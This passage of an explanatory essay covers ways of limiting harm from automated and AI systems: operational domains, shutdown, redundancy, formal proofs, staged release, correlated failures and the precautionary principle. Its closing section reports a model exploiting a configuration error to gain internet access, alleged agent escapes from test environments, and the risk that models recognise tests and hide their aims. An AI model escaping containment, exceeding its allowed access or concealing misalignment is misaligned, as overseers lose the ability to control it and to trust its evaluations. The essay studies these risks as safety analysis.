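Another way to limit the damage is to restrict where the system operates. Engineers define an operational domain, divide it into scenarios and look for the hazards in each. In Dietterich's example, a car cuts in from the left in front of a self-driving lorry on a freeway. The engineers choose an acceptable risk of death, here one in 100 million hours, and work out requirements such as a minimum following distance. The restriction works only if the system stays within it, and a routing error sent Waymo's car onto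 a freeway outside its domain.

A shutdown mechanism limits harm that builds up over time. The total harm is at most the rate of harm multiplied by the time it takes to notice the problem and stop the system. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* illustrates tail risk with the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements and American shares lost close to a trillion dollars in value within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped end the fall. Stopping is less useful for a system that has no safe state to stop in, such as an aircraft in flight.

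Redundancy adds a second component in case the first one fails. The National Academies suggest radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) for situations where a camera fails to recognise an object. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that makes both fail, such as heavy snow, both will miss about one obstacle in 20,000, which is 50 times as many.

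A formal proof can cover every possible input, including ones that nobody has thought of. For example, if a small program sits between a robot's learned controller and its motor, engineers can prove that the motor never receives a command to exceed walking pace, whatever the controller outputs. The proof uses no sample, so it doesn't assume anything about the distribution of cases. But it applies to a model of the robot, and if the model assumes that the wheels always grip the ground, the proof doesn't cover a robot sliding down an icy hill. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, proved that it prevents one program's data from reaching another. In 2018 other researchers showed that attackers could extract secrets by timing the operations of common processors, a method that the proof's model had left out.

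Proofs about a large learned model are much harder. The National Academies reported in 2025 that verification methods were orders of magnitude behind the best perception models and could not give meaningful safety guarantees for large general-purpose ones. Changes in the weather are also hard to describe as a precise set of changes to an image. It therefore makes sense to start with the speed limiter, which is small enough to verify and still restricts the learned controller.

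### Releasing in stages

Companies often begin with a small release and expand it if nothing goes wrong. In 2021 Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini analysed this practice, which they call bootstrapping confidence, and found it largely sound in the right circumstances. A company can use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how quickly it can expand the release.

Suppose the assessors' initial confidence that the software has no serious fault is θ, and the system then makes n decisions without a failure. They will allow a further stage of g × n decisions if the chance of a failure in it is at most 1%. If x is the chance that faulty software would have survived the first n decisions, the chance of a failure in the next stage is

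(1 − θ) × x × (1 − x^g) / (θ + (1 − θ)x).

The assessors don't know x, so they use whatever value makes this result largest and then look for the largest acceptable g.

| Initial confidence that there is no fault | Largest next stage, as a share of the clean record | Stages needed to make the record ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7% | 64 |
| 90% | 29% | 9 |
| 99% | No limit | 1 |

If assessors start out 90% confident that the software has no fault, a system with 100,000 clean decisions could make about 29,000 more, then another 38,000 if those are also clean, and so on. The release can therefore grow exponentially, though fairly slowly. At 99% confidence there is no limit, because the chance that the software has any fault is only 1%. The assessors can't tell from the clean record whether they were right to start at 90% instead of 50%.

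Releasing in stages reduces the number of failures that happen before anyone can react, but it doesn't make a first failure less likely in the long run. If faulty software fails once in 100,000 decisions, releasing it at a scale of 10 million decisions a day will cause about 100 failures on the first day, while a stage of 29,000 decisions would cause 0.3 on average. But at 90% initial confidence, the chance of at least one failure while the record grows tenfold is up to 7%, whether the company takes nine stages or one. Staging is therefore a large advantage if each failure causes moderate harm, but not if the first one would be ruinous.

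The calculation is also valid only if failures show up before the next stage begins. A medical program whose bad advice takes five years to harm anyone could pass every monthly review until then.

### Many copies with one flaw

Expanding a release usually means running more copies of the same system, and these copies can fail together. Suppose 1,000 robots each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing each day. If the failures are independent, they average one a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in nine million. Now suppose instead that a faulty map update arrives on one day in 1,000 and makes every robot fail that day. The average is still one failure a day, but the failures come 1,000 at a time, about once every three years. A town can clear one stuck robot from its pavements each day, but 1,000 at once could block ambulances, so the total harm may be much greater.

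A shared flaw also makes a clean record much less informative. After 100 days without a failure, the fleet has logged 100,000 robot-days, and the rule of three gives a bound of 0.003% per day if failures are independent. If a shared trigger causes them, the record contains only 100 trials and the bound is 3%. Adding another 9,000 robots wouldn't lower it. A stage therefore has to last long enough to include the conditions that affect every copy.

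In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but those computers had already crashed. It has since released such updates in stages.

### Precaution against ruin

Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argued in 2014 that some actions should not go ahead, even in stages, until their proponents have shown they are safe. Their precautionary principle applies only to risks of ruin, meaning irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system, such as the global ecosystem. It does not cover accidents that stay local, however terrible.

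Their argument is that ruin ends the game, so no later benefit can make up for it, and that small risks of ruin accumulate. If an action has a probability p of causing ruin each time, the chance of ruin after n repetitions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which approaches 1 as n grows. With a p of one in 10,000, it reaches 63% after 10,000 repetitions. A cost-benefit analysis of a single repetition could easily approve the action every time.

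The conclusion depends on p staying roughly the same. If the risk started at 1 in 10,000 and halved with each repetition, the total could never exceed 2 in 10,000. So the argument is weaker for a technology that people learn to control as they use it, and stronger if each new version is more powerful than the last, because p may increase.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that if the precautionary principle, in its general form, forbids any action not proved safe, it also forbids doing nothing, since inaction has risks too. Rejecting nuclear power may mean burning more coal, and delaying a drug leaves patients untreated. Waymo's driverless taxis have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, but a regulator that demanded proof of safety first would have prevented the driving that produced both the benefit and the evidence.

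Taleb and colleagues avoid most of this objection by limiting their principle to ruin, since a city without driverless taxis does not face ruin. Sunstein has also supported a narrower principle for catastrophic harms, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Both still require deciding which technologies could cause ruin. Taleb and colleagues included genetically modified crops, a classification few scientific bodies would accept. Their principle also gives no clear answer when releasing a technology and withholding it could both be ruinous. For example, the same AI system might help someone design a pandemic virus and help others stop a natural one.

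### Systems that improve under stress

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, apply Taleb's idea of antifragility to AI and argue that developers should use small shocks to prepare a system for larger ones. In their terms, a robust system withstands a shock, a resilient one recovers from it, and an antifragile one is better afterwards. They object that developers usually test robustness once, on a fixed benchmark, although attackers and conditions keep changing. They want developers to routinely test systems against rare events and attacks, even after release.

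The formal argument concerns developers with a mistaken picture of the world. Suppose they overrate their chosen plan by at least 10 units, misjudge the best possible plan by at most 1, and believe their own is better by at most 2. Their plan is then at least 10 − (1 + 2) = 7 units worse than the best one. More data won't reduce this gap if they keep treating the dangerous outcomes as impossible.

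The theorem Jin and Lee rely on shows that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct mistaken beliefs that lead to a catastrophe. It doesn't show that every developer will have such beliefs, so it doesn't prove their conclusion that black swans are inevitable in complex AI systems.

Jin and Lee argue that experiments with shocks should take place in simulations or at a small scale, where a system can recover from failure, and that antifragility should supplement ordinary safeguards, not replace them. This is their reply to the objection that such experiments sound reckless when safety requires caution, and it makes their proposal compatible with the precautionary principle. The method applies only to failures that someone survives, because otherwise nobody is left to learn from them.

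It also depends on people learning the right lesson, which is not guaranteed. For example, Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after the company updated their software to prevent it.

Dietterich recommends counting near misses and anomalies because they can reveal a new kind of failure before it harms anyone. Some near misses are easy to overlook. If a car has to stay two metres away from pedestrians and a pedestrian jumps out of its path, the car may record a distance of more than two metres and report no problem. To find this near miss, developers have to ask what would have happened if the pedestrian hadn't moved.

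Constant improvement conflicts with the staged approach in one respect, because a system that changes every week never builds up a long clean record for any one version. The developers would need another reason to believe that an update has not introduced a fault, such as a proof that it leaves the speed limiter unchanged.

### What organisations do now

The National Academies, whose report covers physical systems such as vehicles and medical robots, conclude that today's learned components are not yet good enough for safety-critical use, partly because the statistical methods behind them give too little weight to rare events. They base this point about rare events on how the methods work. The 97% accuracy was observed, but nobody has measured a learned component reaching the one-in-a-billion target. The Academies recommend an "outer loop" that detects new situations, collects data on them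 and retrains the system, which is close to what Jin and Lee propose.

AI companies have adopted several of the damage limits described above. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists as one shared element a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the company has suitable safeguards. This condition depends on what a model can do, so a company doesn't have to wait until it observes harm.

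OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for research, employee use and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next of these stages. The company trains its most capable models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out of their isolated environments. It paused training and evaluation of those models from September 20 to October 1 because one had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

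OpenAI also says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt the job. Output from its most capable research models also stops if the control system becomes unavailable. Engineers can measure the response time by giving the instruction, but that doesn't tell them how often a model will need stopping, and it excludes the time before anyone notices a problem. A model that takes 100 actions a second could take 3,500 of them in the 35 seconds after the instruction, and many more before it.

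EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents allegedly escaped testing environments. The count alone doesn't give a failure rate, because 80 escapes would be a high rate in 1,000 test runs and a very low one in a billion. But if the allegations are correct, the incidents are enough to show that escapes happen.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes how, in August, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it trained and tested models at a smaller scale. In this staged approach, the system itself grows at each stage. A small model's clean record is evidence that a larger model is safe only if the larger one behaves similarly, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capabilities and behaviour with scale among its limitations.

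OpenAI wants developers to write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable, before they continue any frontier training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls this an aspiration. It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, so evidence from earlier models may not carry over.

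Anthropic's report is closer to a complete safety case. It expresses its main claims in words such as "unlikely" instead of numerical rates. For example, Anthropic claims that its models are "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned across many situations without the company's knowledge. (Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. The experience of earlier models includes no known failures but covers only a few models, and concluding "very unlikely" from all four kinds of evidence is a judgement.

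Combining the four helps most if they would fail for different reasons. If each had a one-in-five chance of missing a misaligned model, and they failed independently, all four would miss it one time in 625. But a model that could recognise tests and hide its aims might pass the behavioural tests, and the same ability might have hidden misalignment in earlier generations. If there were a one-in-ten chance that both failed for this reason, the chance that all four missed the model would be at least one in 250, even if the other two still failed independently. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

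METR has reviewed a series of these reports and agreed with them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on experience with earlier models and on the limited capabilities of the models available at the time. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) also cited several weeks of public use of Claude Opus 4.6 without a major incident. With heavy use, such a record can rule out obvious, frequent disasters, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that would misbehave only in rare circumstances or without anyone noticing.

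The latest review is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

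Limited capability works like a cap on losses, since a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is fairly safe whatever its aims. But nobody enforces this cap the way the bank enforces its $50 limit, and the company's ordinary work is to raise it. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks.
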